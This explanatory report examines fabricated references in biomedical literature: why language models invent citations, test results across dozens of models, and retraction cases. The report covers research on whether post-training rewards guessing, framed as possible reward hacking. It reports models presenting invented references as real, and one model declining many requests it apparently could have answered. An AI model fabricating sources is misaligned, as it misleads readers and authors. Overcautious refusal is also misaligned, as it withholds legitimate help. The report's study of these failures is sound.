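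Comparing each author's papers with one another would remove most of these difficulties. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) does this for other aspects of citation. Its measure of AI writing scores some papers above zero even before 2023, when the score reflects only a standardised style or older software. The paper can therefore test whether the link between that style and citation changed once language models became widespread. The same method could test whether an author's papers contain more fabricated references when their AI scores are higher, and whether that link was absent in 2021. Field, native language and habitual carelessness could not explain such a result, but a rushed deadline on one paper could.

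## Why language models invent references, and how often they do so when tested

Papers with more AI-assisted writing contain more fabricated references, but a paper mill's staff could have invented those references and used a chatbot only for the prose. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers get the references directly from a language model, so no person could have invented the fake ones.

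### How a model writes a reference

Suppose an author asks a chatbot for a trial showing that daily walking lowers blood pressure in people over seventy. The language model writes its answer by adding one likely word after another. Its training text included many reference lists, so it has learned that surnames and initials come first, then a title, a journal, a year, a volume and page numbers. It can also produce a likely title, because exercise trials have similar titles, and likely surnames and journals, because certain ones often appear near words such as "hypertension".

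The parts of a reference follow patterns, but the connections between them don't. The title "Walking and blood pressure after seventy" doesn't indicate that Harlan and Petrosyan wrote the paper or which volume it appeared in, and nothing predicts its PMID. A model can reproduce these connections only if it has stored them from its training text. If it hasn't, it can still write a reference, because some surname and some title are always more likely than the others.

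Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. When asked for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. No such paper exists. GPT-4.1 had combined plausible details, some of them real. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who once published together on another subject, a different team wrote a paper whose title begins "RFM and CLV", and the journal named in the citation exists.

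### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training would produce such inventions even if every sentence in the training text were true. They start from a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid, with equal numbers of valid and false statements. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard, because a model that manages it must in effect reject all the false ones. This gives a minimum for the share of errors in what a model writes:

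errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − (valid answers / false answers) − δ

For references, the fraction is close to zero, because the possible false titles vastly outnumber the true ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model gives the statements it rates as likely the same total probability that they have in real text. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero.

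Some facts cannot be judged from patterns. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete minimum from an idea of Alan Turing's. Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample would be new by taking the share of items that had appeared exactly once so far. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

Suppose a training text links a subject to a supporting paper 100 million times, and 20 million of those links occur nowhere else in it. The singleton rate is 20%, so about 20% of the links in new text of the same kind will be ones the model has never met. Reference lists don't contain entries reading "I don't know", so a model that imitates them supplies a title anyway, and it will almost always be wrong. The full result is:

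errors ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. If N is 100 million, the third term is about 1.5 percentage points, and W is so large for titles that the second term is negligible. A calibrated model would therefore get at least 18.5% of these references wrong. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), uses references to non-existent articles as its opening example.

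But the singleton rate doesn't explain why a model would get a well-known paper wrong, since such a paper appears in hundreds of reference lists. Niimi's results suggest that a paper must appear far more than two or three times for a model to cite it correctly. GPT-4.1 suggested five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science, and Niimi checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

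References were more accurate for papers that had been cited more often. The shift from inventing references to recalling them was centred on about 90 citations, and GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word only above about 1,250. Both thresholds are rough because they come from so few references, one model and one field. Titles and first authors became reliable at the lowest citation counts, while co-authors and journal names were usually correct only for papers with about 1,000 citations or more.

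GPT-4.1 made errors even with some much-cited papers. For one set with nearly identical titles, it produced a reference with the right authors but the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which belongs to none of those papers. Niimi scored this as a real paper with errors, but the reference would fail the Lancet team's title test.

Language models recall famous papers but are unreliable on the rest. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of ten models across four fields including biomedicine, the real papers that the models cited had median citation counts from 359 to over 1,100, depending on the model. The audit puts the typical count in those fields between 50 and 100. An author who wants support for a narrow claim usually needs one of these less famous papers. The audit also describes a study of GPT-4o and mental health in which 6% of references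 on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

### Training that rewards a guess

After the first stage, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give better answers. This post-training could teach it to admit that it can't supply a reference, and Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid hallucination by saying "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. When a wrong answer carries no penalty, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer instead lost nine points, the same guess would lose eight points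 on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 90% confident.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared models before and after post-training. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of models with published weights 900 questions on US case law, computing-related science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%.

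Asking for citations also greatly increased fabrication, but only in post-trained models. The increase was 47.8 percentage points larger after post-training than before it. Asking for sources produced considerably more fabrication than asking for an answer of the same length, so length doesn't explain the effect. A language model with web search judged which citations were real, and its searches worked badly for part of the experiment, so some of the fabrication rates are probably too high.

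This fits the idea that rewarding answers that look well supported teaches models to fabricate. But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would have the most effect where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for references they can't recall. Naboulsi's verdict on the role of rewards is "possibly, but not proven". Either way, asking a chatbot for a source makes a false one much more likely.

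These results also replace weaker evidence from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which found that models never cited papers unless asked. The prompts in that part of the audit told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows only that they followed that instruction. It doesn't show how often a chatbot adds a reference of its own while polishing a text full of them, as happened to Topaz.

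### Testing 26 models on biomedical passages

The Lancet letter's figure, that language models fabricate 30% to 69% of the references they write, describes an early generation of models. The team's later preprint supports the same point with three studies from 2023, which probably also underlie the letter's range. In one of these, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had made up 55% of its references, while GPT-4 had made up 18%, already below the letter's range. Another examined medical text from ChatGPT. According to Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, it found that 47% of the references were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and only 7% were both real and accurate.

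*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, which Topaz and colleagues released in September 2026, provides much newer figures. The team took 69 passages from published papers in ten areas of biomedicine and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They gave each model the passage, without web search, and asked it to supply the complete missing reference, with title, authors, journal, year and a PMID or DOI. They used two wordings of the prompt and, where a model allowed it, two settings for randomness.

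This produced 24,518 usable responses. In 55.4% of them, the title matched no paper that the team could find. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to supply a reference. The table shows results for eleven of the 26 models, as percentages of each model's responses.

| Model | Released | Real paper, working identifier | Real paper, no working identifier | Fabricated | Declined |
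|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.1 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.3 | 10.7 | 36.4 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 3B | December 2025 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 18.5 | 0.3 |
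| Mistral Small | March 2026 | 10.8 | 17.7 | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 40.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 52.1 |

The overall 55.4% depends on which models the team chose, and many were small ones that few authors are likely to use. The 35.3% for the five models released in 2026 also depends on that choice. Mistral Small produced about half of the fabricated references in that group, and without it the rate would be about 24%.

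Among models from the same developer, the smallest always gave the fewest real references with a working identifier. The share rose from 0.9% in the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to 12.9% in the largest. This suggests that models are limited by how much they can store, as well as by the problem of facts that appear only once in the training data.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, fabricated more references than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it was newer. It came out in July 2024, too late to explain why fabricated citations in journals began rising faster in the middle of that year, but cheap models like it could have added to the fakes afterwards.

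Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the list of authors right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the others were invented, which fits Niimi's finding that models learn the first author before the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at finding real papers, but Sonnet listed the right authors in 28.7% of cases and Opus in 78.7%.

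### What declining does

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests with a statement that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. When it did give a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. A refusal does no harm to the literature, because the author knows that the reference is still missing.

Ideally, a model would decline only when it would otherwise invent a reference, but Opus 4.8 apparently also refused many requests that it could have answered correctly. Its share of fabricated references was 45% lower than that of Opus 4.6, but its share of real papers with working identifiers was 55% lower. The comparison is rough, because the team collected only 382 responses from Opus 4.8 and did not give every model all the passages. Of the other models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often, in 14.9% of responses.

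### Search, supplied lists and newer models

Language models rarely invent references when they choose from a list of papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten references from a set of papers in the prompt, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched no paper in the set. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.36%, compared with 32.7% when it had to supply a reference from memory in the Columbia team's test. Models therefore invent references mainly because they cite from memory, and a search tool that finds suitable papers should prevent most of these errors.

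Tests of search-enabled products broadly confirm this, although none isolates the effect of search. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions and asked for supporting references. Five people put every question to the paid version of ChatGPT in February and March 2026. Of the 2,736 references they received, 195 (7.13%) were fabricated, 37.28% had a wrong PMID and 49.34% were correct in every detail.

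ChatGPT could search the web during this test, but the researchers did not record when it did. They also chose topics that had formal guidelines, so the relevant trials are probably well known. Their count of fabrications isn't comparable with the Lancet team's. It is too high because it includes real studies that PubMed doesn't index. On the other hand, 30.70% of the titles were wrong in some way, and ChatGPT often blended the titles of similar studies. Some of those blended titles would probably have failed a strict title test.

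In April 2025, Kang, Yuan and colleagues asked each of five chatbots ten questions from parents about a common operation on boys (*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, 2026). DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references (33%) and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of its 33 (15%). Another of the five, OpenEvidence, is a medical tool that retrieves published papers, and all 47 of its references were real.

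Those two percentages make the models look more reliable than they were, because many of the references named only a guideline in general terms. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 19 references to specific works, and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 12. Even with a perfect score on 47 references, the true fabrication rate could be as high as about 6%. Advice with real references could also be unsafe. The clinicians who reviewed the answers gave five of their nine most severe safety warnings to OpenEvidence's.

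Search doesn't guarantee correct details either. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested three leading models with search on 931 papers from four fields. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. When the researchers added a program that copies details from existing records, the share of entirely correct references rose to 78.3%.

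Two models newer than those in the Columbia test rarely invented another kind of citation, to sections of statutes. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections from memory and Gemini 4 Argon cited 3,692. Each model cited only one section that did not exist.

However, models can cite a real statute much more easily than a real biomedical paper. If a law has 300 sections, any number from 1 to 300 gives a real section, even if it is the wrong one, whereas a guessed title almost never matches a real paper. Qwen3-8B, which was tested on both, invented 19.2% of its Thai citations but 91.7% of its biomedical references. The newest models may well do better on biomedical references too, but none of the biomedical tests described here included them.

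### Fifty passages that had carried a fake

Fifty of the 69 passages in the Columbia test cited a fabricated reference when published, and the other 19 cited a real one. The results for those 50 bear most directly on the cause of the rise, but the models' references had different titles from the published fakes, and the identifiers almost never matched.

Models were less likely to repeat an invented reference than a real one in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, which put the same questions to each model three times. References that came up in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, while those that came up at least twice did so 88.9% of the time. Titles given by three or more different models were real in 95.6% of cases.

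Invented references mostly change from one run to the next. Even the model that wrote a published fake would probably produce a different one if someone gave it the passage again, so the low similarity is not evidence against language models. Nor is it evidence for them, since a fake made up by a person would be just as hard to reproduce. The identifiers are even less informative, because publishers' software probably attached most of the PMIDs to the published fakes.

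*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* does not give separate fabrication rates for the 50 passages and the 19, which would be a more informative comparison. If models invented references much more often for the 50, that would suggest the published fakes arose where models have trouble recalling a real paper. This evidence would not be conclusive, because people might also struggle to find support for such passages.

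### Model-made fakes and published ones

A second way to connect the experiments with the literature is to compare general features of the fake references. The ten-model audit and Zhao and colleagues' study of arXiv papers both found that fabricated references listed fewer authors than real ones. In the audit, fabricated references averaged 1.81 authors and real ones 2.07, and 5% of the fabricated references used "et al.", compared with 22% of those that matched a real paper.

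The match is less exact than it looks, because the ten-model audit counted a reference as hallucinated unless it agreed very closely with a real record. In 58.3% of the hallucinated references, the agreement fell just short of what the audit required. When the audit checked 75 references with this level of agreement, 71 were to real papers. Its profile of a fake therefore largely describes inaccurate references to real papers.

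Famous names are another feature shared by fakes from experiments and fakes in published papers, though the experimental evidence is indirect. Models prefer much-cited papers when they cite real ones. In published fakes, the traceable authors had more publications and 58.3% more citations than those in comparable genuine references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. The ten-model audit did not measure how famous the authors in its fakes were, so nobody has compared the two groups of fakes directly.

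Author order may be more revealing. The custom of listing the senior author last was 12 percentage points weaker in the published fakes. A model that has stored a first author and has to make up the rest would produce this fault. A researcher inventing a reference would know the custom and could easily follow it, although a careless one might put the most famous name first. The arXiv data come mainly from physics, mathematics and computer science, so the comparison is worth repeating in biomedicine.

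All ten models fabricated more references when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for classic papers. Recent papers have had less time to appear in other texts, and some came out after the models were trained. The 18 fake references in the urinary diversion article fit this pattern, since all were dated 2023 or 2024.

Finally, copying references from a chatbot can produce the mixture of real and fake references that auditors find in journals. ChatGPT's answers in the orthopaedic test contained about eight references each. Most answers had no fabricated references, and the average was one fake for every two answers. An author who copied two or three such answers into a paper without checking would typically add one or two fakes to a list of mostly real references. Someone who made up references by hand to pad a paper could produce the same mixture, but with a chatbot it can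 happen without anyone intending to deceive.

### Why the test rates are so much higher than the rates in print

The highest estimate for PMC is that 0.27% of references were hallucinated in August 2025, whereas the 26 models fabricated 55.4% of theirs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a test counts only references that a model has just written, while a journal's reference lists also include those that authors found themselves. Authors, reviewers and editors have also had a chance to remove fakes from those lists. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues regard the rates of 19.9% to 91.4% in earlier experiments as probably an upper bound.

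How often models invent references also depends heavily on the task. GPT-4o-mini fabricated 83.4% of references when it had to fill a gap in a biomedical passage. When the models in the ten-model audit were asked for the main papers on broad topics, 16.7% of their references did not closely match a real one. In an earlier study of a hip fracture guideline, which Bernstein and colleagues used for comparison, the figure was 7.9%. Filling a gap is hardest because few papers fit a particular sentence, while a request for important papers can be answered with those the model has stored best.

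The measured rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Allaf and Ozcan asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics and counted the responses with any hallucination. The share was 89.8% when they treated every citation their program failed to verify as a hallucination, and 74.2% when they included only citations for which the program had completed its search and found nothing. Their questions were also unusually hard, since 45 of them mentioned something that doesn't exist.

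We can still estimate how much unchecked copying it would take to produce the rate of fabricated references in print. The calculation treats that rate as the share of all references that authors copy from a model without checking, multiplied by the share of those that are fabricated and the share of fabrications that get past peer review. For the last share, we can use as a stand-in the 85.3% of fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints that were still there after publication.

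If models fabricated references at GPT-4o's rate of 35.9%, authors would have had to copy about one reference in 110 from a model without checking it to produce the 0.27%. At ChatGPT-5's rate of 7.13% in the orthopaedic test, they would have had to copy about one in 23. Both shares are easy to believe when most biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance, so language models could have produced all the excess. We don't know whether they did, because nobody has measured how often authors copy references unchecked.

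If language models caused the whole 12.8-fold rise, and authors moved from a model as unreliable as GPT-3.5 Turbo to one like GPT-4o, which fabricates 41% less, then the number of unchecked references they took from models, relative to the number of papers, would have had to rise about 22-fold. If they moved to one like GPT-4o-mini, it would have had to rise about ninefold. AI-assisted papers grew only 4.7-fold, so in either case authors would also have had to take more references from models per AI-assisted paper, or check fewer of them.

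## Papers whose authors or journals explained the fake references

A few authors have explained how fabricated references got into their papers. Their accounts differ in what they had asked the chatbot to do.

### Formatting a list of references

In July 2026, *PNAS* retracted a commentary about immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain after its editors noticed references they couldn't verify. The authors, at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, admitted that they had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to turn the PubMed ID numbers of the papers they were citing into formatted references, and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references did not turn up in public databases, according to 李想俣 and 梅宝's *谁的锅？* (2026, "Whose fault is it?").

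Language models are bad at turning PMIDs into full references unless they can look the numbers up. A model working from memory has to guess the title and authors behind a PMID, and it can infer a plausible subject from the article it is helping with. PubMed or any reference manager would have converted the numbers correctly.

If the authors' account is right, they had chosen real papers, and each fabricated reference replaced one of them. The commentary's statements may then have had proper support that readers couldn't find. The authors could confirm this by producing the original list of PMIDs.

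The same mistake might account for some of the fabricated references that the Lancet team found. If an author leaves the PMIDs in the list, each invented title appears next to the PMID of a real paper on the same subject, and the team's program was designed to find such mismatches. PMIDs that publishers' software added later should more often belong to papers on other subjects, although a paper from a specialist journal would still be on a related subject. Comparing each invented title's subject with that of the paper its PMID belongs to would give a rough idea of how many fakes began as genuine references.

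In November 2025, a pharmaceutical journal published a similar case, an article criticising PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Five of the article's 17 references do not appear to exist, and three more have wrong DOIs or links, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One of the five credits Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with an article he did not write. An author said that ChatGPT was used to check the references for mistakes. That would explain the fakes only if ChatGPT also rewrote the references and the author pasted its version into the paper.

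### Looking for sources

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry on 28 May 2026 because several of its references did not exist. Its only author was a high-school student in Massachusetts, according to Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026). The journal found that the author had used generative AI "to identify and understand referenced sources" without adequately verifying them, according to the notice reproduced in Information for Practice's *Retraction: Relational accountability in AI-driven pharmaceutical practices* (2026). The journal did not say which AI tool the author used.

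Of the accounts given here, this account is closest to what happens in experiments on language models, where someone asks for sources and receives invented ones. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the paper's peer review, and its publisher declined to give details. The author agreed to the retraction but did not answer Retraction Watch's questions about how the references got into the paper.

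Six weeks later the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted another paper, on the ethics of the Enhanced Games, after *Bioethics* published a critique pointing out references that did not exist. The author told the journal that they had written the text themselves and used generative AI "to understand referenced sources", according to Information for Practice's *Retraction: Panem, corticoids and circenses* (2026).

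That explanation is incomplete. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a paper must already have the paper, or at least know of it, so either the chatbot also suggested sources or the references came from somewhere else. There is another reason to be cautious about this author's account. Leiter (2026), in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, relays Johann Go's observation that the author claimed to work for the French anti-doping agency, though apparently nothing on the agency's website confirmed it.

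A university investigated a third case. In October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published a paper on falling fertility in Hong Kong by Bai Yiming, a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and Professor Paul Yip. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). Yip said he learned of the problem when allegations circulated online, and that Bai had used AI to help with referencing and had not verified the citations (Ngo, 2025, *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*).

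The journal first defended the paper, then retracted it on 15 December. Two days later the university said its investigation had confirmed that AI generated the non-existent references (RTHK, 2025). Bai had not declared the use of AI and faced disciplinary proceedings, and Yip resigned as associate dean (The Standard, *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references*).

"Help with referencing" could mean finding papers or formatting them. The number of fake references fits finding papers reasonably well. If Bai had taken the whole list from a model as unreliable as GPT-4o was in the Columbia team's experiment, about 22 of the 61 references would have been fabricated. But a less reliable model that supplied only part of the list could have produced the same number.

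### Polishing a text, or generating all of it

Topaz had asked the chatbot only to polish his commentary, and an editor queried the fake reference before it reached print. A less attentive editor would have published it, and Topaz would probably never have known it was false. Even honest authors who use a chatbot for polishing may therefore be unable to explain a fabricated reference. Most AI-assisted papers probably involve some polishing, so it could produce many fakes even if it rarely adds one to a paper.

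No author in these cases has admitted to having a chatbot write a whole paper, except as a hoax. In October 2025 a researcher in mathematics education, tired of unsolicited invitations from journals, sent the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* a nonsensical manuscript generated entirely by ChatGPT. The journal published it, as the researcher recounts in a guest post for Retraction Watch about pregnancy cravings for prime numbers. The hoax shows that at least one journal will publish such a paper, but not how many authors submit them in earnest. Paper mills have an obvious reason to generate papers this way and to hide it.

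### The urinary-diversion paper

*Comparative analysis of ureteroileal anastomotic stricture rates* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the Lancet team's most extreme example. Of the 30 references checked, 18 were fabricated, and no one has publicly explained them. The paper compares two ways of joining the ureters, the tubes from the kidneys, to a piece of bowel in 46 patients whose bladders one surgeon had removed. *Frontiers in Oncology* published it on 24 October 2025, after two reviewers had assessed it. The authors had declared that they used no generative AI.

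The printed reference list has 33 entries, of which 31 are dated 2023 or 2024 and 32 have a DOI. In eleven entries, the DOI contains a year between three and nineteen years earlier than the date given for the article. One of these, for an article in a journal from the paper's own publisher, Frontiers, is dated 2023 although its DOI contains 2016. Two entries for different articles give the same pages of the same volume of the *Journal of Urology*.

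The text doesn't always match the reference list either. It cites "Kim et al. (2023)" for a finding about swollen kidneys and "Smith et al. (2023)" for one about a fluorescent dye, but the entries at those citation numbers are dated 2024 and have Westerman and Ahmadi as first authors.

Someone may have changed the list after writing the text, perhaps to attach real papers' authors and DOIs to entries that had none. A chatbot asked to fill in missing details could have produced this mixture, but so could a person working by hand. Ordinary typing errors are unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies in the list, but the inconsistencies don't show who or what invented the titles.

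By June 2026 Frontiers had attached an expression of concern (a public warning) to a paper and begun an investigation. The corresponding author said they were cooperating and would not comment until the journal reached a conclusion, according to 网易's *生物医学论文引文造假率3年大涨十余倍* (2026) ("Fabrication rate of citations in biomedical papers rises more than tenfold in three years"). Frontiers said it verifies DOIs through Crossref to detect fabricated references. An invented title with a real paper's DOI would pass that check unless the software also compared the titles.

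A reader questioned one reference in Tang and Zhao (2025), *Research Progress and Clinical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review about care for older pregnant women, and the publisher then found problems with others. An author replied to the publisher's questions but could not resolve them, and the journal retracted the review that December.

Outside biomedicine, the three editors of an education journal signed an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references cited non-existent articles or named the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked them for details and retracted the editorial in November 2026 because their answers did not address its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

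### How far to trust the explanations

These accounts establish that authors who use language models can end up publishing fabricated references, but not how often this happens. Publishers had acted on very few of the affected papers in the Lancet audit, so hardly any authors have had to explain the references publicly.

The cases are also an unusual sample, because none of the papers reports a clinical trial or a laboratory experiment. The *PNAS* paper and Topaz's draft were commentaries, the two retracted medical ethics papers presented arguments, and the Hong Kong paper was about demography. Commentaries and ethics papers may attract more readers who look up the sources, or their authors may be more willing to use a chatbot to help with writing. The *PNAS*, Hong Kong and pharmaceutical papers and the student's paper all came out between September and November 2025, so they are not direct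 evidence of why fabricated references began to rise steeply in mid-2024.

An author who made up a reference, or bought the manuscript from a paper mill, may also falsely blame a chatbot and admit only to carelessness. The journals' notices mostly record what the authors told them. The Hong Kong explanation is more credible than the others because the university investigated the case itself, although it was judging its own staff and student.

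But some authors have a reason to hide their use of AI, because many journals require them to declare it and they didn't. Others, like Topaz, might not know that a chatbot had added a reference. Concealment and ignorance would lead us to undercount the cases language models caused, while false confessions would lead us to overcount them. We can't tell from a handful of retractions which error is larger.

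A saved chatbot conversation would be much better evidence than an author's recollection, because it would contain both the request and the answer. A journal could check whether the false titles in the answer matched those in the published paper. Journals could ask for the conversation whenever an author blames a chatbot, though some authors will have deleted theirs.

### Mistake, misconduct and retraction

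Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the Lancet letter, they write that authors "incur responsibility for the entire content of that paper", and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. This rule would apply whether a chatbot or a person invented the reference.

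Resnik disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on "the role the citation plays in supporting the results of the study". Topaz similarly would retract a paper when the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but he thinks a correction is more proportionate when a paper has one or two that are incidental to its main findings.

Topaz gives the urinary-diversion paper as an example of one that deserves retraction, but it doesn't fit his rule neatly because its main results come from the 46 patients. The authors cite other people's work mostly in the introduction and discussion, so removing the 18 fabricated references would leave the operating times and complication rates unchanged. The better reason to retract it is the number of fakes, which makes it hard to trust the authors' care with anything else, including the patient data.

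Readers had the same argument in the comments under Retraction Watch's article. One wrote that fabricated citations prove that the authors have not read what they cite. That is usually a reasonable inference, but if the *PNAS* authors' account is true, they may have read every paper whose PMID they gave to Copilot. Another reader asked whether journals should also retract papers that cite real work for claims it doesn't support. Such citations are far more common than fabricated ones and can mislead readers just as badly. Automatic retraction is practical for fabricated references because a journal can prove that a paper doesn't exist much more easily than it can prove that an author misread one, but this doesn't show that fabrication is the worse fault.

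A retraction also does not establish misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct includes an element of intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it has occurred. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* described the undeclared and poorly supervised use of AI in the Enhanced Games paper as "a form of misrepresentation", but did not call it misconduct. In September 2026, Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case alleging that a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, contained hallucinated references, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Dignum denied the allegation.

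Leiter, a philosopher who writes about the academic profession, suggests that journals jointly impose a five-year ban on authors who submit work with fraudulent AI-generated citations. Sabine Kleinert of *The Lancet* told 林 that the journal rejects manuscripts with inappropriate hallucinated references, even if it had initially accepted them. If the problem is widespread, the journal may suggest that the authors' institution provide better training in using AI.

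The retractions so far don't settle the dispute, because several were made for more than one reason. The *PNAS* commentary also contained a figure made with generative AI, which the journal forbids, and the peer review of the student's ethics paper was manipulated. The Enhanced Games paper is a clearer precedent, since it was retracted for its non-existent references and the undeclared AI use that produced them.

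Topaz's approach would spare many more papers than Bauchner and Rivara's, because the audit found only one or two fakes in most of the affected papers. Some of those papers will contain more fakes that the audit missed, so a journal would have to check the whole reference list before deciding that a correction was enough.

Journals' rules could also affect how authors explain fabricated references. If journals treat a chatbot's mistake more leniently than deliberate invention, anyone caught with a fabricated reference has a reason to blame a chatbot. That excuse helps less if journals retract the paper in either case, though it might still help in a university's misconduct inquiry.
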